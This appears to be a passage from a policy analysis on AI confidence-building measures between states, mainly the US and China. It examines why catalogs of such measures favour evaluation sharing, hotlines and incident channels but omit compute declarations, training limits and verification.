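| Datasets | 2023 catalog | Test questions, and examples of requests a model should refuse |
| Results | Shoker and colleagues' 2024 article | Information about the other side's model, if it believes the figures |
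| A supervised demonstration | Shoker and colleagues' 2024 article | A chance to see how the model behaves in the room |

The last two come from *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, March 2024), written by four of the 2023 catalog's authors. The paper proposes that governments exchange the results of evaluations and red-teaming. It also suggests private exercises in which two or more countries probe a model together. The parties would exchange the prompts they used only once there was enough trust.

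That order differs from the 2023 catalog, which treated dataset sharing as a fairly low-risk place to start. The two are compatible because the catalog mostly covered exchanges of public information between AI companies, while the article covered governments and military AI. But a negotiator who knew only the phrase "evaluation sharing" could easily confuse the two kinds of exchange.

The 2024 article proposed exchanging results among countries that had endorsed the American political declaration on military AI. According to Camp and Bachman, 55 countries had endorsed it, but China had declined. As proposed, the measure might build confidence among partners while leaving out China, the rival whose AI worries Washington most.

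Sharing test results could make a hotline more useful. Shoker and colleagues argue that if a country has already disclosed a flaw in a system, others are more likely to believe it when it later blames an accident on that flaw. Without the disclosure, the explanation might sound like an excuse. Exchanging only test methods wouldn't help in this way, because the other side would learn nothing about the particular system.

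Diplomats have dealt with unclear terms before. In 2013, OSCE members agreed to share lists of their national cyber terms and work toward a common glossary. For AI, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have been publishing a glossary in installments as part of their unofficial dialogue. Neither effort requires a government to reveal anything about its systems.

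### Which measures keep their place

Some form of evaluation sharing recurs more consistently than any other measure. The most common form is exchanging evaluation methods, which appears in the 2021 catalog, the 2024 UNIDIR list and the 2026 menus. This form also reveals the least to a rival about any particular model.

Some kind of emergency line appears in every column except UNIDIR's. Incident sharing is nearly as common. The later documents often combine the two, as in the US–China channel for AI incidents.

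The 2023 catalog listed red-teaming as a separate measure. The US–China menus mostly treat it as a topic for experts to discuss alongside evaluation. This is a weaker version, because the 2023 catalog proposed that people from different organizations probe models together, and discussion doesn't give them the same experience.

Provenance measures had only recently appeared by 2023, and only one of the eight later documents in the comparison, Xiao's, includes them. One possible reason is that provenance became a domestic matter. The 2023 catalog noted that watermarks were prominent in commitments AI companies had just made to the White House, and that consumer protection efforts were already developing some of the catalog's suggestions. The later catalogs also concentrate on cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated research, where labeling videos is of little help.

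### Do cheap measures recur?

Shoker and colleagues divide CBMs into additive measures, which have states adopt a new practice, and restrictive measures, which limit what states do or have. All five measures that recur in the catalogs are additive. Shoker and colleagues also write that governments find CBMs convenient because the measures require little trust, have no legal force, don't need approval from the US Congress, and can be revoked in protest.

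Some authors choose measures for this reason. MacCarthy and Schonander write that their expert exchange "should not be a negotiation where one side gives something up", which rules out most restrictive measures from the start.

Yet the lack of a limit can't be the whole explanation. A compute declaration is additive too, since a government could list all its data centers and still build more, but no catalog here proposes one. Provenance is also additive, and most later authors dropped it.

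How much a government would have to give up explains somewhat more. The 2021 pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is a limit, but a government that already does so gives up very little by making it. The United States and China endorsed that principle in 2024, before they had agreed on any AI incident channel. A list of data centers limits nothing but could reveal a good deal. So authors and governments may care more about what governments would have to give up than about whether a measure restricts them.

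This is still only a partial test because the catalogs rarely estimate costs, which makes it easy to assume afterwards that a popular measure must have been cheap.

### Do the catalogs copy older measures?

The catalogs draw on older diplomacy. Horowitz and Scharre based their incidents agreement largely on the 1972 naval agreement, and compared shared safety research to the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975, when American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. The 2023 catalog compared an office for AI incidents to the emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks. Puscas built her classification from measures for cyberspace, outer space and biology.

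Shugart, who drafted measures for uncrewed ships and aircraft, argued that measures based on existing rules are the most likely to succeed, because negotiators can start from behavior both sides already accept. Diplomats can also adapt wording from the UN cyber talks and the 1972 naval agreement.

But precedent doesn't explain why authors picked these particular measures. The same history includes inspections of army exercises, limits on how many exercises a state may hold, and yearly declarations of biological laboratories. Even the autonomous incidents agreement contributed only its exchange of information to the 2023 catalog.

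Arms control precedent also does not explain well why evaluation sharing recurs. The 2023 catalog compared system cards, which include test results, to documents used in aerospace and medicine, not to anything in arms control. AI companies were already publishing system cards and some of their evaluations before the workshop met. The measure probably recurs partly because it gives a diplomatic purpose to something companies already do.

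Something similar happened in cybersecurity. According to experts at UNIDIR, many technical specialists who handle cyber incidents see the UN's talks on cyber CBMs as a rebranding of existing standards. Puscas reported broad agreement that the UN process still had value because it brought governments together and reduced misunderstandings. A familiar practice can thus become more useful when rivals commit to it, but its presence in a catalog doesn't show that it is new.

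### Who cited and worked with whom

The links among the authors are close enough that we shouldn't treat each catalog as an independent vote:

- The 2023 catalog defines three of its five risks by citing an article that Horowitz wrote with Lauren Kahn. It also cites Horowitz and colleagues' 2020 article on military AI, Horowitz and Scharre's catalog, and Puscas's 2022 framing paper.
- In March 2021, two months after publishing Horowitz and Scharre's catalog, CNAS held a panel on CBMs for AI. The speakers included Horowitz and Kerstin Vignard, who led UNIDIR's support team for the UN cyber talks. Vignard had co-written a UNIDIR paper that Puscas later cited.
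- Horowitz and Scharre, Puscas and Shugart all cite Marie-France Desjardins's work on CBMs.
- The 2023 catalog had two co-authors from CNAS. Another co-author, Miles Brundage, later argued for a US–China deal on AI in Brundage and Werner (2025), *America First Meets Safety First*. A fourth, Robert Trager, co-wrote the Bucknall paper.
- By 2025, Brookings, which published MacCarthy and Schonander's menu, and Xiao's center at Tsinghua had jointly held talks on AI and national security for more than five years, according to Camp and Bachman.

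Incident sharing is the clearest case of a measure being passed on, because the 2023 catalog names the 2021 proposal as a precedent. The other links show only that people had a chance to influence one another. MacCarthy and Schonander, for example, may never have discussed their list with anyone at Tsinghua.

UNIDIR's 2024 list allows a rough check on whether citation helped spread these measures, because its bibliography includes neither the 2021 nor the 2023 catalog. It is the only list in the table without a hotline, and it treats incident reporting and red-teaming only as examples. We would expect this if citation played a role. But Puscas was writing for a much larger group of states, most of which have no need for a crisis line about frontier AI, so her audience may explain the difference just as well.

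Shared authorship doesn't explain the omissions either. The 2023 catalog adopted none of Horowitz and Scharre's limits, although its writers knew of them. Brundage and Trager worked on verification elsewhere. Citation helped spread the measures, but the writers' purposes and expectations probably determined which ones recurred.

### Is recurrence evidence of merit?

Agreement among these ten documents is much weaker evidence for a measure than agreement among independent experts who had tested it would be. Several of the documents share authors or sources, and most rely on argument and analogy rather than tests. Shugart, whose study isn't one of the ten, tried out his measures in a table-top exercise about an imaginary crisis, but he warned that governments might set them aside in a real one.

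He also concluded that successful CBM agreements have been rare and that negotiating them can use up trust. The closest precedents for declarations, emergency lines and contact points give some idea of what to expect.

#### Biological declarations

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have had a yearly declaration to fill in since 1987. For most of that time, fewer than half did so. By 2023, more than 100 of the 185 members did, a little over half.

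Many filings wouldn't guarantee confidence. Russia has filed declarations for decades, yet the United States accuses it of running an offensive biological weapons program and says the filings don't establish what happened to the Soviet program. A compute declaration would need far fewer participants, since a handful of countries have most of the world's AI chips. Its success would depend much more on whether rivals believed those countries' declarations than on how many states filed.

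Experts have also repeatedly warned that scientific advances could make the forms' questions outdated. The original package included a measure to promote contacts between scientists, but members deleted it in 2011. AI changes faster than most of biology, so a form that covered only today's chips could soon miss much of what matters.

#### Military hotlines and naval rules

Washington and Moscow used their hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, exchanging about 20 messages in six days in 1967. In October 2016, the Obama administration used a newer cyber channel to warn Moscow against interfering with the American election. These are only a few occasions in more than fifty years, but a misunderstanding during some of them could have been extremely dangerous.

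Lines between the United States and China have worked less well. After China refused the American call in February 2023, the two countries' top military leaders didn't speak until that December, their first conversation in more than a year. Shugart thinks Beijing treats military communication as a reward for less hostile American behavior, which would make China most likely to cut off contact when relations are worst.

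According to Shugart, the 1972 naval agreement made collisions and near-collisions between American and Soviet ships fewer and less severe. It didn't end them, and in the 1980s Soviet warships were again deliberately bumping American ones.

Agreements between India and China likewise failed to prevent deadly border clashes in 2020. But the agreements had discouraged the use of firearms, so troops fought mostly with fists and clubs, which may have saved lives. Cooperation has since broken down further, and Shugart warns that violating one part of such an agreement can weaken the rest.

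These last two examples support the catalogs' most common measures only indirectly. The naval and border agreements also contained rules about how forces should behave, so it is hard to separate the effect of those rules from the effect of communication. An AI incident channel without such rules might achieve less.

#### The UN's cyber directory

The UN opened a global directory of contact points for cyber incidents in May 2024, and more than 100 states named contacts within roughly a year. The biological declarations took more than three decades to reach that level of participation, but naming an official is much easier than surveying a country's laboratories every year.

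So far, the directory has mainly helped officials know whom to contact. The UN sends test messages to check that the contact details still work, and states have practiced using the directory in exercises. There appears to be no public case of it calming a serious dispute between rivals. This is only weak evidence against the directory, because it is still new and such a case might stay secret.

### The value of a channel that nobody uses

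A hotline can be worthwhile even if it goes unused for years, because it costs little to maintain and one clear message in a crisis could prevent a war. Counting messages is a poor way to judge it, since a low count may mean that there have been few emergencies.

An unused hotline is valuable only if someone would answer it. Operators in Washington and Moscow tested theirs every hour, which showed that the equipment worked and that someone was at the other end, but such tests can't show whether leaders would allow a reply in a crisis. A refused call is therefore a much worse sign about a hotline than a long period without calls.

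Routine exchanges can also reassure people by continuing during a crisis. Shoker and colleagues point out that Russia kept sharing information about its missile launches with the United States during its invasion of Ukraine. The notices gave Washington some reassurance when many people feared nuclear escalation, and a sudden stop would have been a warning.

This defense doesn't extend to yearly declarations that states neglect to file. A declaration works by giving others regular information, so a missing one is a failure even in a quiet year. An AI incident channel might need to carry routine reports of minor failures and also include a line that officials keep ready for the rare emergency. The routine reports would show that each side answers honestly when little is at stake.

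## Why constraint and verification measures were missing

At least six explanations could account for the missing measures. The two with the best support are that the 2023 authors expected states to refuse limits and intrusive checks, and that they were mostly trying to prevent accidents and misunderstandings. This support comes partly from the authors' own written statements. The idea that CBMs exclude limits by definition is wrong. Poor verification methods and American export controls on chips each explain part of the gap. The suspicion that AI companies kept limits off the list rests only on their interest in doing so.

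### What needs explaining

Horowitz and Scharre listed several limits for military AI in 2021, and UNIDIR's 2024 list allowed for limits on how states use AI. But the two early catalogs that covered general-purpose AI, the 2023 catalog and UNIDIR's list, contain no compute declarations or training limits. Both discuss verification without proposing it, although other researchers were already publishing ways to monitor large training runs.

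The three missing measures also differ from one another, so an explanation for why one was missing may not apply to the others. A compute declaration limits nothing. A training limit restricts developers but needn't reveal anything if nobody checks compliance. Verification reveals a lot, even when the rule being checked is mild.

### Do CBMs exclude limits?

Some experts, including Lonergan, use "confidence-building" to mean roughly just sharing information. Under that definition, training limits would belong in a different kind of document, and there would be no reason to expect them in these catalogs.

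But the UN's repository of military CBMs includes limits and inspections. UNODA also lists exchanging information on the location of nuclear facilities. Exchanging the same information about data centers would be a compute declaration.

Shoker and colleagues adapted their categories from this repository, so they had seen these examples. Their introduction also gives "on-site monitoring of technology capabilities" as a historical example of a CBM. They can't have thought that the definition ruled out inspections.

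Habit is a more plausible reason than the definition of a CBM. People who write about limits on weapons usually call them arms control and discuss them in separate publications from CBMs. Scharre and Trager, for example, each helped write a catalog of CBMs and discussed stronger controls elsewhere. This habit may have kept training limits out of the catalogs, but it doesn't explain why the catalogs lack compute declarations, which are ordinary transparency measures, or verification, which had its own section in 2023.

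### Would states refuse?

Shoker and colleagues expected states to resist limits unless their rivals accepted them too, but their evidence was thin because it was one country's advice about a different technology. They cited a French defense ethics committee that had advised continuing research on autonomy in weapons, partly to counter enemies who might develop autonomous weapons.

Arms control research provides much better evidence. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive and both sides should often be better off with limits. The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat, but that doesn't explain why states don't let inspectors in more often to prove that they aren't cheating.

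They answer that inspectors learn more than they need to check compliance. An agreement must be transparent enough that cheating would probably be detected, and secure enough that the inspecting side can't gain too much from whatever else it learns. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

#### An example with a data center

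Suppose China has a data center with 100,000 H100s and agrees not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips could reach that limit in about a month, so the United States wants some assurance about how China is using them. American data centers would pose the same problem for China. These numbers are invented, and the calculation simplifies Coe and Vaynman's model.

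Say the agreement is worth 10 points to each country, compared with having no agreement. If China cheats, it has a 10% chance each month of a breakthrough that would leave it 55 points better off than having no agreement. The agreement ends if China makes the breakthrough or gets caught. If *d* is the chance that the United States detects a secret run in a given month, cheating doesn't pay as long as

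10 × (0.1 + 0.9*d*) ≥ 0.1 × 55

The left side is the value of the agreement multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from a breakthrough. The inequality holds if *d* is at least 0.5, so the United States needs at least a 50% chance of detecting a secret run each month. If a breakthrough were worth 82 points, the United States would need at least an 80% chance.

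The next question is how much access would provide that chance, and what else the access would reveal:

| What the United States sees | Chance of detection per month | What else it learns | Value of exploiting this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images only | 10% | Very little | 0 |
| Also a list of sites and chips | 20% | China's total compute and where it is | 3 |
| Also power readings | 60% | When the chips are training and how often they fail | 7 |
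| Also full records of the work | 90% | Training methods and any military projects | 15 |

The United States might exploit what it learns by sabotaging the data center or cutting off parts that China can't easily replace. If this would gain it less than 10 points, it has no reason to do it and lose the agreement. Power readings therefore meet both requirements when a breakthrough is worth 55 points. When a breakthrough is worth 82, only full records would detect cheating often enough, but China couldn't safely provide them. The two countries would reach no agreement, even though both would prefer one.

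In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying. Agreement is difficult because inspections can also expose other secrets at the inspected site.

Daley lists realistic examples of those secrets for AI. Inspectors might learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organizes its training. A country also has to consider what a rival's future AI could infer from data the country hands over today. Better analysis can make cheating easier to detect, but it can also make inspections more dangerous for the country being inspected.

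#### What happened with weapons

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three sets of negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not air or land forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies could count them. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed the weakness of its forces, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

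Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing inspections. The office responsible for hiding the programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. An inspector who could rule out secret weapons there would also have learned how to reach him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had weapons to hide.

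The United States and the Soviet Union eventually found a way around the problem for intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s, Washington proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The 1987 treaty instead relied on more limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted ones.

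A similar device for AI might report only whether a training run had exceeded the limit. It would solve the problem in the example if it kept the 90% chance of detection but cut the value of exploiting the information from 15 points to below 10. Daley calls this property "filterability" and says it is still conjecture whether frontier compute monitoring can achieve it against a determined state.

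#### How well this fits the catalogs

If authors reasoned this way, they would propose limits that outsiders can observe or that few states want to break, and omit limits that require inspecting sensitive buildings. The 2021 catalog fits this pattern quite well. Other countries can watch how an autonomous ship behaves, and a state that already keeps humans in control of its nuclear weapons has little reason to break a promise to do so.

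The trade-off also affects ordinary dialogue. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials valued the talks for what they could reveal about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Beijing good reason to say less.

But Coe and Vaynman explain why governments don't sign agreements, and experts can propose agreements that governments won't sign. Shoker and colleagues recommended hotlines while describing how China had just refused an American call. They warned that their measures weren't equally feasible, so the prospect of refusal didn't automatically keep a measure off their list. They may have considered compute limits much less feasible than hotlines, but they didn't compare the two.

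Governments' positions can change too. According to New Books Network's summary of her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. A list that includes only measures today's leaders would accept may be out of date after the next change of leadership.

### Did anyone know how to check?

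A warship is large and hard to disguise, but AI is software, and outsiders can't see what a chip is computing. Shoker and colleagues noted that verification often depends on having the right detection technology. In 2023, nobody had shown that they could reliably check a rival's training runs, so Shoker and colleagues may have had no credible verification measure to propose.

If this were the main reason, the catalogs should still have included compute declarations, because a government can report where its data centers are without new technology. The Helsinki measures had no inspections, and Horowitz and Scharre proposed their nuclear launch pledge without a way to verify it.

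Some of the 2023 catalog's authors probably also knew about the idea of monitoring compute. Two of them worked at CNAS, and that spring researchers connected with CNAS had published *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre 2023), which explained why large-scale compute might be a good thing to control. The compute used to train leading models had grown ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022, and developers needed thousands of specialized chips running for weeks, so controls could work even if a few chips were smuggled. The article also cited Shavit's method for catching secret training runs.

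A cautious author in 2023 who knew about verification ideas could reasonably have said that the tools weren't ready. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) still describes AI verification as a field that has only recently emerged. Its proposed method would record the data entering and leaving a cluster of chips, which could provide evidence of how the chips were used, but it doesn't address undeclared clusters.

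But that is a reason to propose research, and the 2023 catalog didn't propose joint research on verification either. As a precedent, Daley describes an international group of scientists that spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used some of their concepts.

Negotiators can also narrow a limit to fit the verification methods they have. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but the two numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept rather than a scientific finding. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Imperfect verification can therefore explain a modest proposal on compute better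 than it can explain the absence of one.

### Were the authors worried about something else?

The participants in the 2023 workshop concentrated on human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons, and escalation caused by misperception. Training limits do little about misperception. Limiting the size of the USS Vincennes's combat system wouldn't have made the crew more skeptical of a mistaken reading. UNIDIR's project, which began with military AI, had similar concerns.

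If this explanation is right, authors who fear different dangers should produce different lists, even in the same year and with access to the same research. This largely happened in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) still describes CBMs as a way for rivals to avoid accidental and inadvertent war. It recommends dialogue, shared norms, possible agreements on human involvement in early-warning systems, and the autonomous incidents agreement that Horowitz and Scharre had proposed five years earlier. The article covers AI built for particular tasks and sets aside artificial general intelligence.

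*The Closing Window* (2026) starts from the risk that developers could build catastrophically dangerous AI, and describes a system of training thresholds, research restrictions, and international verification. As groundwork, it suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centers are and how capable their internal AI systems have become. This is a compute declaration used to build confidence, and none of the catalogs in this comparison proposes one.

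The difference in aims explains the missing training limits well but the missing declarations less well, because a government can also misjudge how powerful its rival's AI is. *The Closing Window* argues that sharing the information would help states judge whether a rival was close to building something catastrophic. Shoker and colleagues had already concluded in 2023 that accurate information usually favors stability, although some participants worried that better sensors could make nuclear-armed submarines too easy to find, which would weaken deterrence.

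Reports of large training runs might also have helped limit the spread of weapons by warning governments earlier about models that could help someone build them. The reports would have been less useful against smaller models or models that people had already copied.

### Did the company hosts protect their business?

OpenAI co-hosted the 2023 workshop, and ten of the catalog's 23 named authors worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Hugging Face. A training limit could have restricted some of these companies' most important work. Declaring their chips might have revealed to competitors how much they were investing. Most of the seven measures would burden a company much less, and AI companies were already doing some of them.

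Shoker and colleagues showed concern for trade secrets when they discussed system cards and incident reports. But protecting secrets is different from blocking limits, and many independent experts would also want a reporting scheme to protect secrets so that companies would join.

Companies had a motive and an opportunity to keep limits off the list, but there appears to be no direct evidence that any company removed them or discouraged anyone from proposing them. The proceedings don't record which ideas the participants rejected. They state that the paper doesn't represent the views of any author's organization, and some participants remained anonymous.

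UNIDIR's 2024 list and the menus from Sandia, Brookings, the Asia Society and Tsinghua were written without an AI company as host, yet none of them proposes compute declarations or training limits. This is partial evidence that company influence was not the main reason such measures were missing.

By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported work on ways to slow AI development, but this doesn't show what they wanted in 2023. Their leaders may have become more worried since then. A company may also oppose a limit that binds it alone but support one that binds its competitors too.

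The hosts could also have influenced the catalog in a more innocent way, since a workshop with many company staff will probably produce ideas that companies can carry out themselves. OpenAI could publish a system card without asking anyone, but it couldn't declare every data center in the United States. It could still have offered to declare its own computing power, but the catalog doesn't suggest that companies do this.

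### Export controls and the problem of counting chips

In October 2022, ten months before the workshop's catalog came out, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lamberth and Scharre described this as compute restriction in practice and wrote that, if it succeeded, it would effectively lock China out of the most advanced AI. At the time, the controls affected only an estimated 1% of China's chip market, but the two expected that share to grow.

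According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, researchers first discussed restricting compute as a way to keep anyone from misusing advanced AI. One influential example was a 2018 report whose authors included Miles Brundage, who later helped write the 2023 catalog. Between 2021 and 2022, the focus shifted to China.

This made chips an awkward subject for confidence-building. Suppose China gave the United States an honest list of its data centers and the chips in each. American officials could use it to see which banned chips had reached China, work out how they got there, and block those routes. In the earlier example, the value of exploiting the list might rise from 3 points to more than 10. China would then refuse even the first step, before any discussion of inspections. American negotiators would also have trouble presenting chip declarations as a gesture of trust while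 trying to stop China from getting the chips.

The timing of the export controls only partly supports this explanation. The 2021 catalog came before the controls and also had nothing on compute, although its subject was military AI. UNIDIR wrote for all UN members, most of which had much less at stake in the dispute. The controls also didn't prevent later proposals. The United States has revised the controls several times, and in April 2025 it banned exports of a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. *The Closing Window* still proposed exchanging data center locations the following year.

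Export controls probably matter most for the US–China menus. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to keep export controls out of the AI talks, and it would be hard to discuss chip declarations without raising them. Their position is close to direct evidence, though they didn't mention declarations or say that this was why they omitted them.

The Cairo Review's essay, which argues against the controls, goes further and claims that American policy blocked progress toward an international system for AI safety. This claim is too strong, because the two governments held AI talks in Geneva in 2024 and agreed on an incident channel in September 2026 while the controls were in force. The controls may still have limited what the two sides could discuss.

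### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The catalogs themselves changed only a little. Compute declarations and training limits went from "absent" to "discussed but not proposed" in the pacing proposals of August and September 2026. An explanation gains support if the condition behind it changed before then:

| Explanation | What changed | Before the pacing proposals? |
|---|---|---|
| CBMs exclude limits | Nothing | No |
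| States would refuse | The United States and China agreed on an incident channel, but no limits on AI development | No, the agreement came afterwards |
| No one knew how to verify | Much more research, but few tested devices | Yes, mostly by mid-2025 |
| The authors feared other dangers | More concern about automated AI research and loss of control | Yes, by July 2026 |
| Companies protected their business | OpenAI and Anthropic supported ways to slow development | Yes, from June 2026 |
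| Chips were a tool of denial | The controls changed but remained in force | No |

Verification research grew steadily. The references in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* include work on checking a model's training data from July 2023, on locating chips from April 2024, and on the six layers of verification from July 2025. By July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* could compare eight detailed proposals, one of which listed as many as a hundred policies. This research made it easier to discuss limits seriously, but most of it had been available for a year or more before the catalogs changed, so it probably didn't trigger the change.

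Concern about automated research changed much closer to the time. The employees' letter came out in late July, and the Institute for Progress responded to it in August. But the companies' statements began in June, so the dates can't show whether authors were responding to the danger or to companies' new willingness to talk about slowing down.

Governments had given little sign that they would accept limits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* reports that Vice President Vance, when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The pacing proposals therefore appeared without any clear change in what states would agree to. In response, the proposals mainly recommended preparation and postponed the limits.

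### Why the modest lists continued

Ignorance of verification methods and pressure from company hosts can't fully explain why these measures were missing. The 2026 menus for US–China talks were not hosted by an AI company, and they came out when detailed proposals for declaring and checking compute were easy to find. Yet none of the menus includes a compute declaration or a training limit.

At least some of these menus reflect an awareness of the larger dangers. The Asia Society considered loss of control, and MacCarthy and Schonander considered red lines, but they judged that the governments weren't ready. That supports the explanation based on refusal. Horowitz's 2026 article is better evidence for the explanation based on different dangers, because accidental war is his subject and he recommends measures against it.

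The governments' actions are also consistent with the expectation that they would refuse. Despite the mistrust and accusations of AI theft that Lim and Kok described, the governments agreed on an incident channel, which lets each of them decide what to reveal when an incident occurs. A list of data centers would reveal much more, even if there had been no incident.

Several of the explanations are still hard to separate. Export controls are one reason China might refuse to declare its chips, so export controls and expected refusal both predict the same omission. If the United States lifted the controls and China still refused, the controls would look less important. Authors may also choose which dangers to write about partly by considering which measures governments would accept. If so, the 2023 authors focused on misperception partly because they expected refusal. Workshop notes could help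 settle this, especially if they showed that someone had proposed declaring compute and how others replied.
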